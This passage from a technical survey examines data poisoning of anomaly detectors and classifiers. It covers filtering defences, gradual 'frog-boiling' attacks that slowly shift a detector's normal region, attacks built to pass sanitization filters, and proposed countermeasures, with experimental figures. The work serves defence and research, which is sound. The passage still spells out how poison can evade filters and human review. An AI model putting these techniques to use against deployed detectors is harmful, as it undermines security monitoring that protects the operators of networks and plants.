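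*Defending OC SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* reports that poisoning reduced the accuracy of a one-class support vector machine for intrusion detection to 0.5 in most settings, far more damage than the weak attacks on such machines did in Weerasinghe and colleagues' tests. Filtering the training data with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN brought accuracy close to its original value or above it. This filter should work well when poison is sparse or separate from honest data. A chain of accepted points leading out from the honest data is harder to filter out, because DBSCAN puts the whole chain in the same cluster as the honest data if the points are dense enough.

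### Voting among short time slices

A filter can reduce its dependence on any one period by comparing new data with data from many periods. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) did this for detectors that inspect the contents of network packets. They trained a small "micro-model" on each three-hour slice of 300 hours of traffic, then checked every packet in the next 100 hours with all 100 micro-models. The system removed any packet if the share of micro-models that flagged it was above a threshold $V$, and trained the final detector on the rest.

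This works if an attack appears in only a few slices. Let $N_p$ be the largest share of micro-models that any one attack has poisoned, so that they accept it. The remaining share, $1-N_p$, must exceed $V$ for the vote to remove the attack, which gives the condition

$$1-V>N_p .$$

The researchers tested two sensors on real traffic to three servers, called www1, www and lists, which already contained attacks on forum software. They chose $V$ between 0.15 and 0.45 to give the best detection:

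| Sensor and server | Attack packets detected, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0 → 100% | 0.07 → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0 → 100% | 0.01 → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0 → 100% | 0.04 → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0 → 77% | 0.84 → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40 → 61% | 6.02 → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64 → 87% | 64.14 → 2.40% |

Sanitization improved Anagram's detection greatly. Without it, the sensor had learned these attacks as normal and missed all of them, and adding a model of known attack signatures raised detection to only 17 to 20%. But the test set contained just 70 to 99 attack packets per server, from the same few attacks, so the 100% detection rate applies to a narrow range of threats.

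The method failed when the researchers placed one attack packet in every slice and in the data for the final model. With $V = 0.35$, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29 and 38%, while its false-positive rate barely changed. At that threshold, an attacker needs to poison only 65 of the 100 slices, which means sustaining the attack for 195 hours, or just over eight days.

The micro-models learn from everything in their slice, so the attacker can send the target without approaching it gradually. If an operator instead applied the vote to incoming traffic and trained each new micro-model only on what passed, the attacker would need intermediate points. In the stepping-stone example, each point would have to appear in 65 slices before the next could pass. The nine steps would take about 73 days instead of nine rounds of retraining, but the vote would also keep new legitimate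 behaviour out of the model for about eight days.

Cretu and colleagues proposed sharing information between sites to counter persistent attacks. Each site sent the others a model of the traffic it had removed, which they used to clean their own data. When only one of the three servers was poisoned, its average detection rate was between 45 and 52%, and sharing restored it to 100%. Subtracting the shared features directly took less than half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled false positives. Checking the original packets against the shared models took between 11 and 33 minutes and avoided the increase.

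The defence works only if another site has received the attack and flagged it as abnormal. This is plausible for a worm that hits many networks, but less likely for intermediate points that an attacker designs for one detector, because other sites may never receive them. A dishonest site could also share a model of legitimate traffic as if it were abnormal, making the other sites discard that traffic.

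Cretu-Ciocarlie, Stavrou and colleagues later studied the problems that arise when detectors calibrate and update themselves without a human expert (*Adaptive anomaly detection via self-calibration and dynamic updating*, 2009). This setting is closer to repeated retraining than the original experiments, which built each model once.

### Testing what each point does

Another way to judge a training point is to measure how much it harms the model. Nelson describes a defence called Reject On Negative Impact for SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from labelled e-mail. The defence trains the filter with and without a candidate message, compares the accuracy of the two versions on held-out messages, and rejects the candidate if it lowers accuracy too much.

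In the attack that motivated this defense, the attacker sends e-mails full of ordinary words. Once the filter has learned them as spam, it starts to block legitimate messages that use those words. With an initial training set of 10,000 messages, 101 such e-mails, about 1% of the total, were enough to make the filter unusable. Each attack message contains thousands of words, so a test on held-out mail should reveal its effect.

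Gradual poisoning of an anomaly detector is much harder to catch this way. In the sensor example, suppose the held-out data are legitimate readings from 46 to 54. The attacker's first two readings, 55 and 55.4, change no decision on the held-out data. A third reading at the edge of the region would make the detector flag 46, so the defence would reject that reading. But the attacker can instead send a reading of about 52.55, which brings the mean to 51 and the region to 46–56. The detector now accepts the target of 56, even though none of the attacker's readings changed a decision on the held-out data.

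Held-out attacks would help if they resembled the target attack. An operator who has some should use them to compare each retrained detector with a trusted original, because losses that are acceptable from one version to the next can add up to a large one.

### Fixed filters and filters learned from poisoned data

Much of the formal work on sanitization concerns supervised classifiers, which learn to separate labelled examples of two classes. The attacker in these studies usually wants to increase errors generally, not to get one target accepted. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) calculated the worst damage any attack could do to a linear support vector machine after a filter had removed outliers.

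They combined two filters. The sphere filter removes points too far from the mean of their class, and the slab filter measures distance only along the line between the two class means. Let $F$ be the set of points that pass, ε the number of poisoned points as a fraction of the number of clean ones, and ℓ the training loss. For any model θ, define

$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

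The learner chooses the model with the lowest total loss, so its loss can't exceed that of any fixed θ. Against a fixed θ, the attacker does the most damage by repeating the highest-loss point that the filter accepts. The smallest value of $U$ is therefore an upper bound on the training loss under every possible attack. It also approximately bounds the test loss if the model performs about as well on new clean data as on its clean training data and the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter.

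The team first used the true class means in the filters, which an attacker can't change. On images of the digits 1 and 7, no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limit was 7%. They then estimated the means from the poisoned data. With 30% poison, the error rose to 40% on the digits. On images of dogs and fish, it rose to 22%, compared with a certified limit of 10% for the fixed filter. The poison had moved the estimated class means and rotated the slab, so points that the clean filter would have rejected could pass. With 5% poison or less, they could still certify the filters on both datasets.

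A fixed filter isn't always enough. On film reviews from IMDB, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filters used the true means. Each review had 89,527 possible word features, many of them irrelevant to its rating, which gave the attacker many ways to design harmful points that looked normal.

The distinction between fixed and learned filters applies directly to anomaly detection. A self-filter is a learned filter, and each round of retraining gives the attacker another chance to change it. The certificate applies less well because it requires a convex loss, which rules out autoencoders, and limits only the average loss on honest data. A gradual attacker can get a target accepted while leaving that loss almost unchanged. Steinhardt and colleagues also present the method as a tool for comparing defences at the design stage, since computing the bound requires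 clean data.

### Attacks designed to pass the filter

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters that learn from the combined clean and poisoned data. Two were the sphere and slab filters. The other three remove, respectively, points with a high training loss, points far from the main directions of variation, and points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour. Each filter removed 5% of each class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past these filters, but those attacks were not designed with filters in mind.

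With 3% poison, their own attacks raised the error of a spam classifier from 3% to 24% and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%, whichever of the five filters was in use. For two-class support vector machines, they proved that an attacker can put all the poison in just two places without making it less effective. A point with several copies is at zero distance from its nearest neighbours, so the neighbour filter does not flag it. Concentrating the poison also helped it evade the filters based on loss and on main directions, while explicit constraints kept the points within the limits of the sphere and slab filters.

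Training a model and then removing the points with a high loss is unreliable, because the attacker can first choose a bad model and then look for poison that fits it well. The poison then has a low loss once the learner adopts that model. An autoencoder that drops the inputs with the largest reconstruction errors could have the same weakness if it has already learned to reconstruct the poison.

One of the attacks raised the error on the dog and fish images only from 1% to 8% with 3% poison, and had no appreciable effect on the digits. The sphere filter was essential in these experiments, because without it the attacker could place points arbitrarily far away. The neighbour and main-direction filters contributed almost nothing.

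Stronger regularization sometimes made the classifiers easier to attack, because they became less able to fit the few poisoned points without changing the rest of the model. By contrast, when a centroid is pulled towards a trusted centre, a stronger pull always reduces the displacement. Results from classifiers are therefore useful warnings about filters, but they can be misleading about other defences.

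The later paper *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) supports a similar conclusion for models that predict a number instead of a class.

### Filters for models that learn continuously

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) studies a classifier that updates after every example, which is closer to a detector that keeps retraining. The classifier is a logistic regression model with parameters θ, and each example that passes the filter moves θ a small step. The attacker tries to move θ to a chosen value θ* by repeatedly sending points in the direction of $\theta^*-\theta$. This resembles the best attack on a centroid, where every point lies in the direction of the target.

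A filter that limits only the length of the input vector is provably always weak. The attacker can bring θ within δ of θ* using a number of points proportional to $\ln(\lVert\theta^*\rVert/\delta)$. A logarithm like this appears when each point closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If each point closes a tenth, for example, 44 points leave less than 1% of the original gap. Lowering the length limit slows the attack but also rejects more honest examples.

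Filters based on the class means can be much stronger. An attacker can still push θ anywhere if the filter accepts points near the origin in every direction, but no number of poisoned points will succeed if it rejects every point that would push θ towards θ*. The researchers found the slab filter the most promising, and all the filters worked better when the two classes were well separated.

A ball-shaped self-filter resembles the weak filter because it always accepts points on every side of the current centre. It is even weaker in one respect, because the ball moves with the centre. Wang and colleagues assumed that the operator builds the filters from the class means of clean data and that the attacker can't change them, so their filter stays fixed while the model keeps learning.

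### Recent guarantees and repeated retraining

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not closed this gap. Ozbek and colleagues study one-class and other detectors trained on contaminated archives, and they explicitly distinguish this setting from poisoning during online adaptation.

In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) test whether a dataset has been poisoned, based on the idea that poison must be statistically related to the clean data to have its intended effect. This idea is attractive for gradual attacks, whose individual points look normal. However, the test is not designed for a detector that chooses its own next training set.

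*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) examines how much of a supervised linear classifier's training data an attacker must change to alter its prediction for one input. This measure is much closer than a bound on average error to the attacker's aim of getting a target point accepted. Finding the exact amount is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case, and the paper calculates lower and upper bounds instead.

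The nearest guarantee for repeated updates is still the certificate by Bose and colleagues, which allows the attacker to watch the model and adapt, but only within a fixed set of permitted points. For a simple centroid, their argument also works when that set moves with the detector. In one dimension, with a radius of $r$, an honest mean of zero and a current centre θ, the average-out recursion behind the share ceiling becomes

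$$E[\theta'-\theta]=\frac{1}{n}\big[\nu r-(1-\nu)\theta\big].$$

The certificate needs a function λ of the current estimate. Choosing $\lambda(\theta)=n\theta/(1-\nu)$ and using the displacement θ itself as the loss gives

$$E[\lambda(\theta')]+\theta-\lambda(\theta)=\frac{\nu r}{1-\nu}$$

for every θ. In units of the radius, this is exactly Kloft and Laskov's ceiling of ν/(1−ν). It also keeps the limitations of that ceiling. To cover real self-filtering, the calculation would have to include the honest points that the moving region rejects. No published certificate seems to do that for an anomaly detector, and for an autoencoder there is not even a simple description of the region to put into the formula.

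## Telling slow poisoning from honest change

A filter that judges points one at a time can miss gradual poisoning because each point looks ordinary. The whole stream contains more evidence, but there is a limit to what any analysis can get out of it. The argument rests on three premises:

1. The detector must follow some honest drift.
2. An attacker can produce a stream with the same distribution as that drift.
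3. The rule that updates the detector sees only the stream.

If all three hold, the rule can't treat the attack differently from the drift. It either follows both or follows neither.

### Two histories of one server

Suppose an online shop receives 10,000 requests a day and signs up a reseller, whose software sends longer requests than ordinary browsers. The reseller sends few requests at first and adds fields to them a few at a time, so nearly all the requests pass the detector's filter. After 60 days it sends 4,300 requests a day, or 30% of the shop's new total, and the detector's normal region has grown to include them.

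Now suppose there is no reseller, and an attacker sends the same requests at the same pace. The detector starts from the same state and receives the same data, so it ends up with the same region. An exploit hidden in one of the long fields gets through. It would also have got through after the honest change, but in that case the detector would at least not have flagged a real customer's requests.

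The imitation doesn't have to be perfect. Let δ be the total variation distance between the two streams, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. For any update rule,

$$P_{\text{attack}}(\text{target accepted}) \;\ge\; P_{\text{drift}}(\text{target accepted}) - \delta .$$

Suppose a single measurement has a Gaussian distribution and the mean of the attacker's stream differs from that of honest drift by 0.02 standard deviations. Over 100 independent points, δ is about 0.08, so a rule that follows the honest drift 95% of the time also follows the attack at least 87% of the time. Over 10,000 points, δ rises to 0.68, and that minimum falls to 27%. Long attacks therefore leave more evidence, but to use it the operator would have to know the honest drift to within 0.02 standard deviations, and the attacker can choose any of the changes that the detector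 would have to follow.

### Where the premises can fail

The first premise is weakest when honest data can drift only in certain ways. A tank can't hold more than its capacity, so a detector never needs to learn that a level above capacity is normal. If traffic drifts in volume but not in the format of requests, the operator can let the detector adapt to volume alone. An attacker can then still use poisoning to hide a flood, but not a malformed request. The drawback is that the detector also flags any new kind of honest change until someone intervenes.

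Sometimes old conditions return, as they do each night or weekend. Korycki and Krawczyk, whose work on drift detectors is discussed below, mention storing a model for each known condition so that a system recovers faster. If the operator builds those models from trusted data and the system chooses between them without retraining them, an attacker can at worst make it choose the wrong model.

A limit on the speed of drift helps much less because, as with a cap on each step, the attacker can simply go slowly.

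Whether the second premise holds depends on what the attacker controls. An attacker who can only add data can imitate the arrival of new customers but can't make old ones leave, and so has to double the total traffic to halve the old customers' share. An operator who tracks absolute numbers as well as proportions can therefore distinguish an injection from a replacement of customers, but not from honest growth. In an industrial plant, the attacker also has to reproduce how the other signals would respond. These obstacles make imitation harder, but it remains possible for an attacker with enough machines or a good simulator.

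### Frog-boiling in network coordinates

A well-known demonstration comes from a network coordinate system, which had to follow honest change. Such a system gives each computer, or node, a position in an imaginary space, so that the distance between two nodes predicts a message's round-trip time between them. File-sharing programs use it to find nearby peers without measuring every pair. In the Vivaldi algorithm, each node repeatedly requests other nodes' positions, measures the delay to them, and moves closer or further away as if connected to them by springs.

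A node can report a false position. Zage and Nita-Rotaru proposed two filters that compare each report with past ones, using variables such as the change in a peer's position and the measured delay. A node ignores any report that falls outside an ellipsoid fitted to earlier data. It also leaves rejected reports out of the history it uses for later decisions, which makes this self-filtered retraining.

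*The Frog-Boiling Attack*, presented in 2009 by Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, showed how to get past an anomaly detector. The attacker first reports a position just beside the victim's own. Each time the victim asks again, the attacker reports a position slightly further along a line towards a distant location. Every report is close to the one before, so the victim accepts it and moves a little.

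They tested the attack on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers, with about 400 nodes. The attackers joined after two hours, once positions had settled. They measured the damage by the median relative error, which is the typical gap between predicted and actual delay as a fraction of the actual delay. The error was about 0.11 without attackers. With 5% of nodes malicious, it exceeded 0.5 by 1,000 minutes. With 11% malicious, it was 0.25 at 500 minutes, slightly worse than the 0.23 that random lies caused in a system with no filter.

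The speed of the attack is less certain. According to the paper's introduction, the error was 0.28 after two hours with 5% attackers. But in its results section, steps of 2 milliseconds took four hours to have any effect, even with 11% attackers. Larger steps of 5 or 10 milliseconds began to work after two hours.

In an extended version of *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Heorhiadi and colleagues also looked for the step size at which the filters start to help. After 16 hours, steps of 10 milliseconds had produced an error of about 0.6 and steps of 50 or 100 about 0.4, but the filters stopped the attack at steps of 250. Stricter settings might have stopped somewhat smaller steps, because the researchers had loosened the published thresholds to suit PlanetLab's variable delays. But even with the looser thresholds, the filters rejected some reports when nobody was attacking.

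The researchers explain that a node has to accept some updates to find its position, and that it has to judge them by recent history because network conditions vary widely. An attacker who influences that history can widen the range of updates the node accepts. These attacks aimed to spoil predictions, whereas someone poisoning an anomaly detector wants it to accept one target, but the weakness in the update rule is the same.

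### Drift detectors that expect an attacker

Many systems decide when to retrain using a separate drift detector, which signals when a model's errors or the statistics of the data have changed enough. Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, point out that such detectors measure how much the data have changed without checking whether the change is genuine. An attacker can use this to trigger needless retraining, or to inject contradictory data during a real change so that the model adapts badly. They also warn that a learner that treats every new pattern as an attack can't adapt at all.

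Some poisoning attacks corrupt individual examples, while others inject a whole false concept, meaning a coherent group of examples that looks like a new source of data. Outlier filters may catch corrupted examples but tend to miss false concepts.

Their own drift detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct both the features and the labels of recent data. It tracks the trend in its reconstruction error across batches and uses a statistical test to check whether that trend has changed. Two additions are meant to resist poisoning. One reduces the influence, during training, of examples that differ strongly from the rest. The other models noise explicitly and switches off inputs that appear corrupted.

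Korycki and Krawczyk compared the new detector with five existing drift detectors on 12 labelled streams, pairing each detector with the same classifier. With up to 25% of labels flipped at random, the classifier's accuracy never fell sharply under the new detector. With injected concepts, all five older detectors eventually left the classifier worse than random guessing. The summary scores are harder to interpret because Korycki and Krawczyk define their measure as the fraction of performance lost to the attack, yet they rank the highest values as best in their tables. The tables probably show performance retained, which would fit the accuracy results.

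Korycki and Krawczyk's experiments don't test attacks that slowly imitate honest drift. Their random label flips are noise, since nobody chose them to do harm. Their false concepts came in bursts of 250 examples, and even 100 bursts made up at most 2.5% of a stream. The researchers assume that honest drift becomes steadily more common while attacks are periodic and small, so persistence distinguishes the two. An attacker who sends a little poisoned data every day and never stops would look like honest drift by that test.

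The absence of a drift alarm is not good evidence of safety either. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) show in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that commonly used methods fail to detect drift in some data streams. An operator who runs a drift detector alongside a classifier also has to test the two together, since Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on malware classifiers work differently against the drift detectors that accompany them.

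### What continual-learning theory proves

The closest formal treatment concerns continual learning, in which a model learns from a series of datasets, called tasks, without going back to the old ones. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study update rules of the form

$$w_t = \arg\min_{w}\Big\{L_t(w)+\tfrac12\,\lVert w-w_{t-1}\rVert_{H_t}^2\Big\},$$

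where $L_t$ is the average loss on task $t$, $w_{t-1}$ is the previous model and the matrix $H_t$ sets how strongly the rule resists change in each direction. The defender chooses $H_t$. (The average-out rule for a centroid has this form, with squared distance as the loss and a penalty of weight $n-1$.)

They classify attacks by how many of the $T$ tasks the attacker poisons, how large each perturbation may be, and whether the perturbations are shifted, meaning that their average is not zero. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to $T$, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed number. A perturbation is bounded if its permitted size grows more slowly than $T$.

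| Poisoned tasks | Perturbation | Average shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Yes | No guarantee of convergence |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Yes or no | Converges with their verification method |
| Frequent | Bounded | No | Converges, and faster with a penalty designed for the attack |

A gradual poisoner who keeps pushing in one direction falls in the top row. In that case, the theorem shows that for some learning problems no choice of $H_t$ can guarantee that the model approaches the right answer, even when all the honest tasks come from one distribution. In the proof, frequent shifted perturbations are statistically indistinguishable from legitimate changes between tasks, so a penalty strong enough to keep out the perturbations also keeps out what the model needs to learn. Kloft and Laskov's upper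 bound on displacement describes a milder case, in which an attacker with a constant share of the data permanently keeps a centroid away from the honest mean.

The verification method for infrequent attacks deals with a real ambiguity. When a model changes a lot, the latest task may be malicious, or it may be honest and correcting the effects of earlier poison. Hu and Duan combine the last two updates so that the influence of everything earlier cancels out. For a model that consists of one number, the calculation is short. Suppose that each task moves the model a fraction $b$ of the way towards that task's own best value $y_t$, and let $u_t = w_t-w_{t-1}$ be the update. Then

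$$y_t-y_{t-1}=\frac{u_t-(1-b)\,u_{t-1}}{b},$$

whatever the model was before. A large result means that the two latest tasks disagree. The system then discards both updates and goes back to the model from before them.

Comparing neighbouring tasks helps a gradual attacker. Moving $y$ by 10 in a single task raises the score to 10, but moving it by 0.01 in each of 1,000 tasks produces the same total shift without the score ever exceeding 0.01.

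The guarantee doesn't cover such an attack. It applies to linear regression in which all tasks share the same true weights, the attacker corrupts only the labels, and the tasks together contain enough information about every weight. When $K$ of $T$ tasks are poisoned, the remaining error is at most proportional to $K^2/T$, which goes to zero as $T$ grows if $K$ stays fixed. If the attacker poisons a constant fraction of tasks, $K^2/T$ grows with $T$ and the bound becomes useless. In the supporting experiments, the attacker poisoned 10 randomly chosen image-classification tasks out of 100, and the method detected every attack.

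The theorem makes the informal argument precise for a large family of update rules that use only the stream. It doesn't prove that a self-filtering detector can't be defended, because in its setting, unlike in anomaly detection, the data have labels, the attacker wants to increase error in general, and the model doesn't select its own training data.

### Information from outside the stream

That leaves the third premise, which an operator can often address. Outside information helps only if it would differ between the honest history and the attack.

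**Trusted reference data** fail this test if the operator collected them before the change, because they are the same in both histories. The operator can use them to measure how far the region has moved and to cap the total distance, but not to tell why it moved. Fresh trusted data can show why it moved. For example, the shop could collect requests from customers it has verified, and an engineer could measure the level of a tank by hand.

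The number needed may be modest. For a single Gaussian measurement and a region that leaves out 0.1% of honest values, the radius is 3.29 standard deviations. If the region has moved by $D$ radii, a test that is wrong 5% of the time in either direction needs about

$$n \approx \frac{1}{D^2}$$

trusted values to tell whether the honest mean has moved with it. That is about 31 for a displacement of 0.18, and about 300 for 0.058, the distances to the furthest and nearest of Kloft and Laskov's web exploits. The expensive part is verifying that the data are honest, again and again, for as long as the detector keeps learning.

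Adding clean old data to training has had mixed results. In Hu and Duan's experiments, a method that replays stored clean examples resisted infrequent shifted attacks better than one that only penalised change, but did significantly worse against frequent noise designed to do the most damage. Old examples also make it harder for the detector to adapt when the change is real.

The stored reference data also needs protection. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* reports two poisoning attacks on the replay buffer of an intrusion detector trained on labelled data. Flipping labels in the buffer, with a budget of 1%, reduced accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053. A backdoor triggered by packet timing left overall accuracy above 0.97 but let through 95 to 100% of attacks with the trigger. Both attacks corrupt stored data and rely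 on labels, so they are more relevant to where reference data should be kept than to gradual poisoning.

Trusted machines can also supply the wrong kind of information. Chan-Tin and colleagues simulated a defence in which 8% of the nodes were trusted. These nodes measured how much an honest node's error normally varies, and the others used the result to filter reports. That measurement doesn't show whether a particular report is true, and the filter flagged very few of the false reports because the attackers kept them within the normal variation. With 20% of nodes malicious, the attackers pulled the network into two groups, until nodes were on average 2.2 times as far from the other group's centre as from their own. The median error didn't change.

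**Labels from investigated alarms** have a similar gap, since successful poisoning points raise no alarm. Analysts would also have to check a random sample of accepted points. If 15% of those come from the attacker, a sample of 20 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If the share is 0.6%, the sample must be about 500 points to give the same chance. Sampling would almost certainly miss a stepping-stone attack that needs only nine points.

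The analyst also has to recognise such a point once it is found. A web request padded with meaningless headers would look odd to a person, but a sensor reading just inside the normal range would not. Korycki and Krawczyk add that attackers can exploit the checking process by submitting many points that seem to come from a new concept. These points look especially worth labelling, so they use up the analysts' time even if every label is correct.

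**The identity of sources** would settle the shop's case if the reseller signed its requests with a key. The operator could then let only authenticated traffic extend the region, but the detector would adapt slowly to anonymous customers, who may send most of the traffic. Like a quota for each source, this method fails where one person can hold many identities. A key also verifies only who sent the data, not whether the data are true, and the attacker in the industrial experiments used a genuine sensor.

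Asking other participants to vouch for a source has failed in at least one test. In the Veracity system, seven witnesses measure their delay to a node and compare it with the node's claimed position, and a majority must find an error below 0.4. Chan-Tin and colleagues attacked the system on PlanetLab with 15% of nodes malicious. Within three hours the network had split into two groups by a ratio of about 3, and no check had failed. The lies stayed within the allowed error, and the attack also moved the honest witnesses, whose positions were used to check the claims.

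**Delayed admission** keeps new data out of training for some days or weeks. It helps only if evidence of poisoning arrives in the meantime, such as a fraud report, a customer complaint or a warning that an address belongs to a network of hijacked machines, because the attacker can wait too. The delay also makes the detector lag behind honest change. If honest data drift by 0.01 radii a day, a delay of 30 days leaves the region 0.3 radii behind, which causes more false alarms. A short delay suits a business that learns of fraud within a week, but it does little in a plant where a false reading may never be discovered.

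**Human review** can use facts that no detector has. The individual requests look normal in both of the shop's histories, but a reviewer who asks why the region grew can find out with one call to the sales department. It therefore makes sense to review the accumulated change since the last approved model. If the system asks for approval after every 0.05 radii, which is less than the distance to the nearest web exploit, an honest drift of one radius a year requires 20 reviews. That is manageable for one detector, but a thousand detectors drifting at that rate would require 20,000 reviews a year.

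The explanation also has to account for the size of the change. An attacker who knows that the shop has a new reseller can send similar requests at the same time, and a reviewer who hears about the reseller may approve everything. If the reseller's own records show 3,500 requests a day but the detector has learned from 4,300, the reviewer still needs to find out where the other 800 came from.
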